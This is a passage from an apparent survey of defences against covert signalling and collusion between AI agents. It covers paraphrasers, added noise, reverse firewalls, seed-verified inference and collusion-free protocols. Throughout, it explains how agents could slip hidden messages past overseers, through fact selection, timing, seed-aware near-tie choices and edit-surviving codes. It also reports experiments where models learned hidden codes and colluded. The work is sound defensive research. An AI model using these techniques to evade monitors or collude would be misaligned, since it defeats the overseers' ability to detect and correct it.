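Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this full guarantee for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their method queries the supplied model to find which input patterns matter, then uses trusted examples to estimate how much each one matters. This takes polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of inputs. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone. But the theorem requires the supplied model to be extremely accurate. For a tree of depth 7 with 128 yes-or-no inputs, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

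The guarantee for linear functions and polynomials is weaker, because it only keeps each answer within $\delta$ of the ideal one. If the function is linear, an attacker can choose any answer within that margin. If the noise in the correct answers is benign, the overseer can use trusted examples to remove any systematic bias, but the attacker can still influence how much the answers vary.

If each answer can be off by up to $\delta$, that error could carry a hidden message even when it is too small to hurt accuracy. The overseer can limit this by adding a random offset to each answer and rounding down to a multiple of $10\delta$. The distribution of each answer is then within a total variation distance of about 0.1 of the ideal one, but the error may grow from $\delta$ to $11\delta$.

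### When nothing is cheaper than relearning

For some tasks, the supplied model is no more useful than a set of examples. If the correct answer to each question is an independent coin flip, for instance, the task amounts to memorising a long list. Knowing one answer doesn't help predict any other, so the overseer cannot replace a suspicious question with random ones.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose a method cleans models for such a task using $k$ trusted examples and $q$ queries to the supplied model, where $k$ and $q are each less than a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Then a learner that never queries the model can do equally well with an expected number of examples proportional to $k+q$. This holds even if the supplied model is perfectly honest, so the overseer might as well discard it and train its own.

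The lower bound applies to overseers that see only inputs and outputs. Another result rules out a general method of this kind that works for every distribution of inputs. Without an assumption about the distribution, querying a model has no general advantage over learning from random examples, so the positive theorems assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which real inputs rarely are.

If a problem has the right structure, however, asking questions can make it much easier. One example is learning which bits of an input are being summed when the answers only show whether the sum is odd or even. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible from random examples with some wrong answers, but it is easy for someone who can choose which inputs to ask about.

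### Checking one input at a time

An overseer could also check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

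If computation is unlimited, defending against backdoors is essentially as hard as learning. Both depend on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender's best chance of winning is $1-\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor in the second term, and never less than one half.

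The defender can achieve this by learning from the suspect function itself. It uses a batch of random inputs and the function's answers to them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, then repeats this with many batches. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. If the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, a batch of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed answer. With enough batches, the defender then wins at least 98.5% of the time.

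If the defender has to be efficient, defence can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. They also prove that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a random function.

Decision trees are a more natural example of how defence can take less computation. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count how many yes-or-no tests the tree runs before it reaches an answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one in $2^{40}$ inputs (about a trillion). To single out so few inputs, either the original tree or the backdoored one must run at least 20 tests on the trigger. The original tree runs that many on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so an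 input that needs at least 20 tests is probably a trigger. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

Defence fails when the class is rich enough to allow *obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that when the class is all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the answer on just one input. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, just as it could detect short-key steganography.

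### Can this work for language agents?

Random self-reduction needs structure that connects the answers to different questions. An overseer can split a sum into random sums, but nobody knows how to split "Should we accept this supplier's offer?" into random questions whose answers settle it. In the 2026 lecture, Vafa listed whether natural language is "random self-reducible in any meaningful sense" as an open problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models.

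The method might work for the parts of an agent's job that are closer to arithmetic. Suppose a pricing agent's quotes should be a roughly linear function of five quantities, such as stock and recent demand. The overseer could ask the agent for quotes under random market conditions and use them to calculate the quote for the real conditions. To keep the result within 1 of the ideal price, the agent would need to be accurate to within 0.01 on most inputs. In Denamganaï's market, where prices range from 80 to 100, an attacker could still hide a signal in that margin of 1. Randomly rounding prices to multiples of 10 would suppress most of the signal, but would also leave very few prices to choose from. Neither step would remove hidden signals from the agent's written remarks.

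Agents also differ from the models in the theorems, which are fixed functions that answer each question separately. Each of the overseer's questions looks like ordinary work on its own, but an agent with memory might notice that several of them lie on a line and change its answers. The overseer must also be able to question the agent freely without its answers triggering real actions, such as placing an order.

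The results of Christiano and colleagues don't depend on natural language being self-reducible, but they assume a randomly chosen trigger. Someone who plants a backdoor for collusion can pick a convenient phrase in advance. If attackers could choose the trigger before choosing the original function, they could make defence impossible even for some very simple classes of functions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose the input but can't influence the task.

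Overseers could instead try to stop anyone from planting a backdoor. Alam and Saalmann describe cryptographic proofs that a company trained its model as promised, using random numbers from an honest party. This would block backdoors hidden in the randomness of training. But these proofs still take too much computation for large models, and they can't show that the training data was honest. For a backdoor planted through poisoned labels, the overseer would still need to collect examples of the trigger before using Kaneko's result to reconstruct the rule.

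## Paraphrasing messages

An overseer can reword a remark about the market, though it can't split the remark into random questions as it could a sum. Before a message reaches the receiving agent, a language model that the overseer trusts rewrites it with the same meaning. Suppose a seller's agent posts "Demand has been brisk this morning" and uses the first letter to signal its partner to keep its price. The partner might receive "Buyers have been active since the market opened", which conveys the same news. The first letter now comes from the paraphraser, whether or not the original letter was a signal. The overseer has to rewrite honest messages too.

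### What an ideal paraphraser leaves behind

Motwani and colleagues prove a limit on how much hidden information can survive. They treat writing as two steps. In situation $x$, an agent picks a meaning from a distribution $h(x)$, then picks words to express it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and picks new words without regard to the old ones. The receiver can then learn about the original text only through its meaning, so the hidden capacity of a message is at most

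$$H(h(x)).$$

This is the *semantic entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the meaning is.

Suppose an agent recommends a supplier and gives four reasons, and in ten places it could use either of two synonyms. Its choice of synonyms can carry 10 hidden bits. The order of the reasons can carry $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, because four reasons can go in 24 orders. An ideal paraphraser removes the 10 bits, but it leaves the 4.6 bits if it treats the order as part of the meaning. A careful paraphraser might do that, since people often put their best reason first. To remove those bits too, the overseer has to impose an order, for instance by sorting the reasons alphabetically.

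The entropy in the bound is that of the actual sender's meanings, and a colluding agent may vary its meanings more than an honest one would. If an honest agent uses one order 90% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other 23, the entropy of the order is only about 0.9 bits. A colluding agent can send 4.6 bits by using all the orders equally, but an overseer that counts them will soon notice. If the colluding agent matches the honest frequencies, it can send only about 0.9 bits per message, which is nearly enough to tell a partner whether to keep its price.

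Real agents will probably fall short of the bound. Motwani and colleagues point out that receivers can't always recover the intended meaning from the words. For example, "she has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor.

Real paraphrasers also fall short of the ideal. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They studied a single model hiding steps of its own reasoning, but their method also works for two agents. They hid random bits in answers written mostly by GPT-4, rewrote the answers with the weaker GPT-3.5, and estimated how much the intended decoder could still recover. The estimate was almost always less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

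Three bits per kilobyte is too little for hidden reasoning, but it is enough to send a one-bit message in about 60 words. Because the rate is an average, longer messages can also sometimes arrive intact. By the formula Roger and Greenblatt used, an average of 2 bits could mean that a 30-bit message arrives intact 8% of the time and is otherwise lost.

### Removing a mark without finding it

The most general argument that an overseer can remove hidden content without detecting it comes from research on watermarks. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, someone can remove any watermark from a model's output without lowering the output's quality, even without knowing the key or how the watermark works.

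It does need two tools, which the proof treats as oracles. A *quality oracle* scores how well a text answers its prompt. A *perturbation oracle* makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and has at least some fixed chance of not making the text worse. The remover proposes a change and keeps it only if the new text scores at least as well as the original. Repeating this produces a random walk through texts that are at least as good as the original. After enough steps, the final text hardly depends on the starting text. It is then almost independent of the key, so the key-holder's test is about as likely to flag it as any other unmarked text.

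In the example with ten synonyms, suppose each step picks one of the places at random and flips a coin to choose the word there. After 50 steps, there is about a 5% chance that at least one place has never been picked and so still holds the sender's choice. If the quality check rejects half of the proposed changes, the walk needs about 100 proposals to complete those 50 steps.

In the general theorem, let $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ be the probability that the key-holder's test flags an unmarked text, $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ the chance that a change preserves quality, and $t$ the number of steps after which the walk is nearly independent of its starting point. The remover then succeeds with probability of about

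$$\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}}{2}$$

after a number of proposals on the order of $t/\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this is 45%. The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes that the walk works only for texts of at least roughly median quality. If it also works for nearly all the poorer ones, the success rate approaches 90%.

The theorem requires that the walk can get from any good text to any other without passing through a bad one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable wherever a watermark is possible, because watermarking also requires many good alternative texts.

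They also expect removal to get easier as models become more capable, and give a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose a request has 1,000 good answers, and someone adds an arbitrary mathematical condition that only one answer in 1,000 satisfies. On average, one good answer remains, and a model that can find it has no choice of answers left in which to hide a watermark. In 2023, models couldn't reliably evaluate even simple conditions of this kind.

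In a practical test, Zhang and colleagues attacked three watermarks in news articles continued by Llama 2 7B, a small language model. The detection score in the table is how many standard deviations a text scores above what the key-holder would expect without a watermark. The threshold for detection is 1.645 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the new version).

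| Watermark | Average score before | Average score after | Quality comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The model that proposed the changes was much weaker than Llama, which wrote the articles. When Zhang and colleagues had the weaker model write articles by itself, GPT-4 preferred Llama's version in every comparison. The same approach removed two image watermarks with a slight loss of quality.

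For an overseer of agents, though, the theorem has a serious limitation, because the walk preserves quality and not meaning. As Zhang and colleagues note, someone removing a watermark from an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade. But a buyer's agent that needs information about demand can't use a different remark of equal quality. The overseer can make the quality oracle reject every change of meaning, but then the walk produces only paraphrases of the original message, and anything the sender hid in its choice of meaning survives, as in the bound of Motwani and colleagues.

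### How well the walk works

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held up well. They used seven kinds of edit, from replacing single words to rewriting whole documents, on texts with three different watermarks. After as many as 1,000 steps, language models could still identify which of two starting texts an edited version came from. The models got all 4,555 tests right, although a few tests required a stronger model.

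To test the quality oracle, the researchers collected human judgements of 795 edited texts. The best automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77%. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) Errors of this size add up over hundreds of steps. On average, the walk removed the watermark from 26% of texts. The rate fell to about 10% when human reviewers also had to judge the new text at least as good as the old one.

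The models that traced every text to its origin may have recognised the story rather than the wording. An overseer wants the story to survive, so this perfect score is a smaller problem than the drop in quality. Human reviewers found that about 60% of the texts that had lost their watermarks had also become worse. These quality judges date from 2024 and earlier, and a better judge would help the overseer unless good texts are separated by bad ones, which Harel-Canada and colleagues consider likely. For example, small edits can't turn a good summary of *Star Wars* into a good summary of *The Lord of the Rings* without producing bad summaries along the way.

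### Messages designed to survive edits

Christ and Gunn (2024) prove in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that some hidden messages can survive a great deal of editing, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that no watermark can survive a determined remover. An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a message remains readable when parts of it change. Redundancy normally creates patterns that an overseer could find. Christ and Gunn show that, under cryptographic assumptions, a code can look random to every efficient program that lacks the key and still tolerate errors in any fixed fraction of its bits below one half. Earlier undetectable watermarks needed long unchanged stretches of text, so simple edits could remove them.

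The two results are compatible because they assume different limits on how much the overseer can change. Suppose a long exchange contains 1,000 two-way word choices, and the overseer makes 80% of them again at random. Half of the new choices will match the old ones, so only 40% of the words change. The exchange can still carry about 29 hidden bits, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. If the overseer makes 95% of the choices again, the limit falls to about 2 bits. It reaches zero only when the overseer makes every choice again at random, as the random walk eventually does.

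Whether paraphrasing works therefore depends on whether the overseer can replace nearly all the sender's choices while keeping the message useful. A light edit that leaves most sentences alone may do almost nothing against agents that share a suitable code, even if the sentences it changes are very suspicious.

Christ and Gunn also assume that the edits don't depend on the key. An overseer without the key will almost certainly meet this condition, and one with the key could read the message. But their guarantee for language models covers words that change or disappear at random, and a paraphraser doesn't edit at random. It merges sentences, moves clauses and adds words, which makes the new text harder to line up with the old. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) describes the theory for arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions as "far from satisfactory",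 although it also extends what is possible. For now, these codes give more reason to doubt that light editing would remove hidden messages than to doubt that thorough paraphrasing would.

### Codes that emerge in training

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the code. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can also develop hidden signals that nobody intended, because the signals increase their reward in training. Its experiments used two forms of reinforcement learning, one that changes a model's weights and one that works through feedback in its prompt. Neither monitoring the messages nor paraphrasing them fully prevented the hidden communication.

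Training can also teach agents to get around the paraphraser. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses this problem for models that write out their reasoning. If a paraphraser rewrites the text throughout training, the model performs worse whenever the rewriting removes information it needs. This pushes the model towards language the paraphraser can reword accurately, but could also push it towards codes that survive paraphrasing.

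The roadmap suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on hidden content. With two sellers' agents, the overseer could check whether their prices fall when the paraphrasing starts. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, the roadmap proposes training with one paraphraser and then using a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first won't survive the second.

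Codes based on meaning may not need to adapt to paraphrasing. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that information carried by ideas survived a standard paraphrase in four open-weight models.

### Rewriting only suspicious messages

An overseer might prefer to leave most messages alone and rewrite only those that a detector flags. *STEGOGUARD-LM* shows how badly this can go. The study used 104 ordinary responses from two small language models and made versions of each with hidden messages. One kind of message was dense, with a bit in nearly every word. The other used synonyms and carried only one to four bits. A small model then rewrote the responses under three policies:

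| Which responses the overseer rewrites | Dense messages disrupted | Synonym messages disrupted | Honest responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a sensitive detector | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a strict detector | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Every row used the same rewriter. The strict detector flagged synonym messages no more often than honest responses, so the rewriter almost never received them, and a better rewriter would have made no difference.

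Senders can also exploit the gap. In a smaller test with the sensitive detector and 48 responses, some senders switched to the other kind of message whenever an attempt failed. By the fourth round, 12 of their 48 messages arrived intact, compared with 6 for senders that never changed their method. All the messages that got through used synonyms. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result is suggestive at best.

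Rewriting may not have closed the channel even for the 103 disrupted messages. "Disrupted" means that the intended decoder failed to recover the whole message. Another decoder might have recovered part of it, and with messages this short, even part of one could matter. Adding randomness to the rewriter didn't help. A synonym message survived intact in 10 of 312 randomised rewrites, compared with 1 of 104 ordinary ones.

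The study measured loss of meaning by having a language model score how similar each rewrite was to the original, where 1 means identical. Under ordinary rewriting, the 48 honest responses in the smaller test averaged 0.987, but that includes 32 that the overseer did not rewrite. The 16 it did rewrite averaged 0.960, and the lowest score was 0.924. The same model rewrote and scored the responses, and no person checked the results. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the rewrite preserved the facts, since "ship 100 units" and "ship 1,000 units" are very similar sentences.

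Some studies of images set a standard for both removing hidden information and preserving the original image. In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) add noise to an image and use a generative model to restore it, whether or not it contained anything hidden. They count this as successful only if the restored image correlates with the original at 0.95 or above and whatever a decoder recovers correlates with the hidden image at 0.30 or below. Their method met this standard for three ways of hiding one image in another. However, a correlation of 0.30 would still be more than enough for a one-bit signal.

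### Altered facts and trusted paraphrasers

A paraphraser that rarely makes mistakes can still distort a long exchange. If it changes a fact in one of every 200 messages, the chance of at least one changed fact in 100 messages is about 39%. Motwani and colleagues add that the agents' histories can diverge, because the sender remembers the original message and the receiver has the paraphrase. Paraphrasing also takes time. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that rewriting GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5 would have added only about 5% to the price in October 2023, but 50% to the delay.

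In the experiments, paraphrasing reduced performance on open-ended requests by 8% but had little effect on maths questions. The maths result may hide a loss of accuracy, because the grader judged only the apparent quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was correct.

The paraphraser also has to be trustworthy. If it is another copy of the agents' model, it may recognise their encoding and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a weaker model that can't decode the hidden content, but a weaker model can't rewrite everything. It might flag a large prime number in cryptographic software as a possible message but be unable to produce another suitable prime. In other software, it may be unable to determine whether swapping two steps is safe. One remedy is to penalise agents for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one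 would do.

A paraphraser as perceptive as the receiver is not enough either. Suppose a text hides $n$ bits, and the receiver and the paraphraser each notice any given bit with probability $q$, independently of each other. A bit gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so on average about $nq(1-q)$ bits get through. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits if $q$ is 50%, and still 2.7 bits if $q$ is 90%.

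### True statements that carry a signal

A faithful paraphraser cannot remove a signal encoded in which true facts an agent states, because it preserves all of those facts. Suppose an agent knows ten relevant facts about a product and mentions three. It can choose the three in 120 ways, so the choice can carry 6.9 bits, even if the overseer rewrites every sentence and sorts the facts alphabetically.

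To remove this signal, the overseer has to decide for itself which facts belong in the message, and it may not know enough to do so. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent whose order of work depends on events the overseer can't observe. If the agent reports its tasks in an unusual order, the overseer can't tell whether one of these events caused it or the agent is sending a signal. Changing the order might destroy a hidden message or make an honest report false.

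A seller's agent could signal its partner to keep prices up by mentioning its full warehouse only on days when it wants this. If the warehouse is full every day, the remark is always true. Rewording the remark won't stop the signal, but the overseer can stop it by deleting the remark every time or adding it every day.

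## Randomness added by the overseer

To send a hidden message, an agent must control some choice. The seller's agent with the full warehouse can signal its partner only because it decides whether to mention the warehouse. If the overseer tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to include the remark, the partner could learn nothing from it about the agent's plans. The overseer can take over a choice like this without knowing whether the agent ever used it to send a signal. The overseer can also leave the choice to the agent and add noise to the result, which is often easier but much less effective.

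### Noise short of one half

Suppose each message hides one bit, and the overseer's random changes flip that bit with probability $p$, independently each time. The capacity that remains is

$$C=1-h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the flip. With $p=0.4$, $h(p)$ is about 0.971, so the capacity is about 0.029 bits per message. Over 1,000 messages that is about 29 bits, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 word choices. Agents that only want to pass on "keep your price up" don't even need a clever code. The sender can repeat the same bit in 65 messages, and a receiver that takes the majority will be right about 95% of the time.

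The capacity reaches zero only when the probability is exactly one half. Near one half, the capacity is proportional to the square of the distance from it, so raising the probability from 40% to 45% cuts the capacity to a quarter. At 49%, 1,000 messages carry about 0.3 bits. Moderate noise also doesn't reliably stop agents that lack a shared key, because the key exchange of Vaikuntanathan and Zamir can tolerate some noise.

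Noise also damages honest content. If a seller describes trade to buyers only as "busy" or "quiet", flipping the word 40% of the time leaves honest readers with at most 0.029 bits too. Noise does little harm only when it affects details that nobody needs, such as the cents in a price between 80 and 100. The 100 possible values for the cents can carry up to 6.6 hidden bits. If nobody needs the cents, the overseer can replace them with random digits, which removes all 6.6 bits and changes the price by less than 1.

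### Reverse firewalls

Encrypted messages contain a lot of randomness that an overseer can replace without changing their meaning. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, use this to protect people whose computers may be working against them. A reverse firewall is a program that sits between a computer and the outside world and modifies messages in both directions. It must not break a working protocol, must preserve the protocol's security even if the computer misbehaves, and must stop the computer from leaking information.

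ElGamal encryption, which their constructions build on, shows how this works. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random number $r$ and sends the pair $(g^r,\; m\,y^r)$, where $g$ and $y$ are public numbers. Different values of $r$ give different pairs for the same message, so a compromised computer can leak information through its choice of $r$. The firewall picks its own random number $s$ and multiplies the pair by $(g^s, y^s)$, which gives

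$$(g^{r+s},\; m\,y^{r+s}).$$

This still encrypts $m$, but $r+s$ is uniformly random however the computer chose $r$. For example, suppose arithmetic wraps around at 23, with $g=2$, $y=8$ and the message 13. If the computer picks $r=4$, it sends the pair (16, 3). If the firewall then picks $s=5$, the receiver gets (6, 2), which also decrypts to 13. The computer had 11 pairs to choose from, enough for about 3.5 hidden bits, but the receiver is equally likely to get any of the 11, whichever one the computer chose. The firewall does this without decrypting the message.

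The formal definition is a game in which an adversary writes a tampered program, and a coin toss decides whether that program or an honest one runs behind the firewall. The adversary then examines the traffic and guesses which one ran. The firewall resists leaks if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than chance, so outsiders can't even learn whether the computer is compromised. Because the firewall holds no secrets, an employer can install several from different suppliers, and only one needs to work correctly.

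A tampered program might also have a backdoor that a particular incoming message triggers. In one of their protocols, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz randomise incoming messages as well as outgoing ones, so that a trigger doesn't arrive intact.

A reverse firewall can't stop a sender from leaking information to the receiver if the protocol exists to deliver something the sender chose. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz note that this makes full protection impossible for commitment schemes, the digital version of putting a value in a sealed envelope and opening it later. The same limit applies to colluding agents, because the sender chooses what to tell its accomplice, the receiver. The firewall can replace the randomness $r$ but not the message $m$. For ordinary language, no known operation provably makes all wordings of $m$ equally likely, so the overseer has to rely on a paraphraser.

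### Random numbers the agent doesn't choose

Language models usually pick each word at random, according to probabilities they have calculated. The perfectly secure hiding methods in effect replace these random choices with encrypted content. An overseer can prevent this by supplying the *seed*, a number from which the software generates all its random choices. The seed and the model's probabilities then determine every word, so the agent can't hide anything in the random choices. The overseer still has to check that the agent used the seed.

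*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a check for a different threat, a compromised server that leaks a model's weights through its answers to users. A trusted server reruns a random sample of the answers with the recorded seeds and compares the words. Checking an answer is faster than writing it because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all its words at once. For one model, the check limited leaks to less than 0.5% of the traffic with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model could then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. *DiFR* (2025) uses a similar comparison and can detect within a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) that a small Llama model used the wrong seed.

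Honest reruns don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this order can change on a busy server. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens in honest answers, depending on the model, and at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of answers. An attacker that knows the seed can hide bits where two tokens are almost tied, because most honest mismatches occur there too.

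Their monitor accumulates evidence over many answers, much as Rose and colleagues proposed for pairs of agents, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1% if honest traffic doesn't change. It raised no false alarms in the experiment, but its success against attackers varied widely:

| Attacker | Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
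| Doesn't know the seed | All four tested | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a large model would take an enormous amount of text, but a one-bit signal such as "keep your price up" would take only about 33 tokens, or two sentences.

The sender must not choose the seed. If an agent can try seeds before it writes, it needs about 1,000 attempts to find one whose output contains the 10-bit pattern it wants, and a rerun with that seed would match perfectly.

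The check also can't detect a leak that is part of the model's intended behaviour, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge. If a seller's agent has private instructions to signal with the first letter of its remark, a rerun with the same instructions and seed will produce the same letter. The check therefore prevents tampering with the choice of words, but not signalling by the model itself. It also requires the model's weights and the full prompt, which competing firms are unlikely to share.

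*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies public randomness to an agent's decisions as well. If four plans are equally acceptable, an agent's choice among them can carry 2 bits. In Tailor's system, a public random number breaks the tie. Someone other than the sender must decide which plans are acceptable, or the sender can signal through the list. Before a message can reach anyone, a small program checks a proof that the agent followed the rules. The theorem limits the total leakage to whatever the agent's remaining choices reveal, plus an allowance for channels such as timing that the system doesn't fully control, so the limit is only as reliable as that allowance. Proving every message took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. When the system proved only a sample of messages, the others took about a third of a millisecond.

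### Poker without hidden signals

Two poker players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large advantage. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) asked whether players could replace a trusted dealer by exchanging messages, without giving cheats a new way to communicate. Keeping the cards secret requires random choices, and players can hide messages in those choices. They proved that such hidden messages are impossible to detect but possible to prevent.

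Their solution is to make all the protocol's random choices before the deal. Players can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can't pass on anything they couldn't have discussed before the game. After the deal, all messages are public, and each action, such as folding or raising, has exactly one valid message. The other players can check that a message is valid, and they stop the game if it isn't.

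The protocol uses proofs with only one valid form to let others check a player's message without seeing the player's cards. Each player has a secret key for making these proofs, and an accomplice who knew the key could use the proofs to learn the player's hidden information. The protocol therefore makes each key depend on random strings that the other players provide in sealed envelopes, instead of letting players generate their own keys. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone receives one, so nobody can use an envelope to pass on a string they have just read. Accomplices can't predict the keys as long as at least one player is honest.

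The proof assumes that trapdoor permutations (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret) exist. It also requires that the game be finite and that everyone can see every action. Lepinski and colleagues show that they can't simply drop any of these conditions on the game, or the envelopes. For example, no such protocol exists for a version of poker in which the others see how many cards a player replaces but not which ones. The proof also wouldn't cover a market where sellers make private offers to individual buyers.

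Players can still signal through the game itself, for instance by the size of a bet, and they can agree beforehand on what the bets mean. They can also cough, wink or vary how long they take to send a message.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), object that sealed envelopes have no digital equivalent and that real ones can carry signals through marks or even their temperature. They instead send every message through a mediator that adds enough randomness to remove any hidden content. They had in mind US radio spectrum auctions, where bidders had found ways to signal to each other despite the rules. If the mediator is dishonest, colluding bidders can communicate, but honest bidders' information stays private and the result is still correct.

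A participant can also send a signal by quitting. If a protocol has 1,024 rounds, the choice of when to quit can carry about 10 bits. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (2009), Alwen, Katz and colleagues reduced the signal to one bit and extended the approach to any joint computation. Their mediator works out each message together with its sender and gives the other participants only a sealed version. If someone quits, the mediator substitutes a dummy, so the others don't find out that somebody quit until the end, and they don't learn who or when. A participant can send that one bit only by ruining the whole computation.

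The mediator must control all communication. Alwen and colleagues describe an Israeli health fund that searched bidders for phones and then kept them in separate rooms during an auction. Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, consider such extreme isolation unrealistic and object that the mediator has to know what the participants are computing. Isolation is easier when one company runs all the agents on its own computers.

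### Random delays and random partners

An agent can also hide a bit in the timing of a message by sending it either immediately or a second later. If the overseer adds a random delay of between 0 and 10 seconds, a message that arrives within the first second must have left immediately, and one that arrives after more than 10 seconds must have left late. All other arrival times are equally likely in both cases. The receiver learns the bit 10% of the time, so 1,000 messages can still carry 100 bits. An agent that is willing to wait more than 10 seconds can transmit every bit.

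A fixed schedule works better. If the overseer releases messages only at the start of each minute, it removes all timing signals within each minute but delays messages by an average of 30 seconds. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz similarly suggest that a firewall fix the time between receiving a message and forwarding the reply.

The overseer can also randomise who works with whom. Computer science conferences provide a rare comparison of this approach with detection. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and some form rings to get each other's papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assigns papers by a lottery in which no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of getting any particular paper. On data from one conference, the lottery matched reviewers to papers 90.8% as well as the best possible assignment.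 Finding the best lottery is computationally easy, but becomes NP-hard if organisers can also set arbitrary limits on which reviewers share a paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) estimates that such lotteries reduce assignment quality by 5–15%.

Detection did poorly on the same problem. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) added rings of 10 reviewers, who bid on all of each other's papers, to paper-bidding data. The best algorithm's flagged group had an average overlap of 31% with the ring, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. The lottery doesn't have to find the ring, but it can't identify anyone to punish. A 50% cap can also still let half of all attempts succeed.

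*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests randomly shuffling AI agents between groups. If only two of 1,000 agents collude, random pairing brings them together about once in 1,000 rounds. But if 300 of the agents run the same model and have learned the same convention, each will be paired with another of the 300 in about 30% of rounds.

Agents can also start colluding with new partners. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents earned rewards by approving each other's work against the rules. When a new agent replaced one of the pair, the newcomer always followed the rules at first, so no pair colluded in the first round. If the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one model, 13 of 15 with another and all 15 with a third. Frequent shuffling may therefore help while most agents are new to the work,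 but a shuffled group soon has few newcomers left.

### Rewriting half the exchanges

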